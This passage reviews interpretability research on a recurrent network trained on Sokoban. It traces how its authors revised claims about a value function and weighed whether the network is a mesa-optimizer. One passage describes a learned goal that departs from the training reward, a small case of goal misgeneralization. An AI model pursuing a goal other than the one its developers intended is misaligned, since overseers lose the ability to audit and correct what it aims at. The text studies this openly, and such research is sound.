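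The June 2025 version had "value function" in its title and a section on what it called the valuation mechanism. It described the activations as "analogues to the DRC's value function" and said that the selection mechanism ensures that the highest-value plans are chosen. Its appendix already included the two-route experiment.

The December 2025 version has a new title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Its abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm" and "part of a learned transition model", and does not mention a value function. The corresponding section is now about pruning path segments. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2026 conference record has the same abstract. The ablation results are identical in the two versions, so the researchers mainly changed their interpretation of the mechanism.

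The later wording fits the evidence better. The experiments directly support the claims that negative activation prunes routes and that strong activation suppresses weaker alternatives. The two-route test counts against the separate claim that the activations also estimate future reward.

The June version examined a single trained network and listed this as a limitation. The revision also reports path channels and plan extension kernels in four more networks, trained separately from different random starting points. All the networks share the same architecture and learned the same game, so the mechanism may still depend on filters that connect only neighbouring squares.

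### The claim of a mesa-optimizer

In June 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues also claimed to have found an agentic mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal and acts on the result. An earlier proposal held that some transformers are mesa-optimizers because they fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider this "hardly agentic behavior".

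In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The final slide, which makes this claim, lists plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function". They define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best one by some criterion, so their claim depends on the value function, the component they are least sure about.

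The network meets much of this definition. It forms more than one route, keeps one and acts on it. It is still unclear whether it picks the best route by a criterion or just keeps the one that connects first and most strongly. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires the system to explicitly represent an objective. The Sokoban network represents where the targets are, and its filters make routes grow toward them. But the published mechanism has no separate score for how well a route achieves the goal. The network's preference for one route over another results from the strength of the linear kernels, the timing of the connection and the inhibition between channels.

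The June version presents the missing step penalty as a harmless difference between the network's learned value function and its training reward, which would make the network a small example of a mesa-optimizer whose goal differs from the intended one. If activation strength isn't a value, a simpler explanation is that the network uses a fast shortcut that usually finds short routes. The two-route test doesn't distinguish a goal of connecting quickly from a mechanism that favours whichever route connects quickly.

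There appears to be no published reply to the 2025 claim, but a reader had raised a related objection to *Pacing outside the box*, a post about the team's 2024 work that already called the network a mesa-optimizer. The reader asked whether the network uses extra thinking time to search or only to extract more complex features from the current board. The path channels partly answer this question. During the extra time, the network does apply more filters, which extend routes, abandon some and select others, but this does not establish that it selects routes by their value.

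An earlier post from the same research programme, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, is a useful comparison. It describes a network that marks the two ends of a path as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spreads both marks through the maze. Where corridors meet, the spread pauses until all but one have filled, then continues as positive if any of the filled corridors was positive. Each maze has only one path between two points, so the network never has to choose the better of two valid paths. The post infers this method from pictures of the output, not from the weights.

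The maze network can carry good and bad signals along a path without estimating the value of any future position. The post describes the network as "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited to be useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network also chooses between valid routes and acts over many steps, but its range of goals is similarly narrow because every known part of its mechanism helps connect boxes with targets.

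Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if language-model agents turn out to search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the agents' goals. In the Sokoban network, researchers can find and edit the network's routes, but no published experiment appears to have given it a different goal by changing a representation of the objective.
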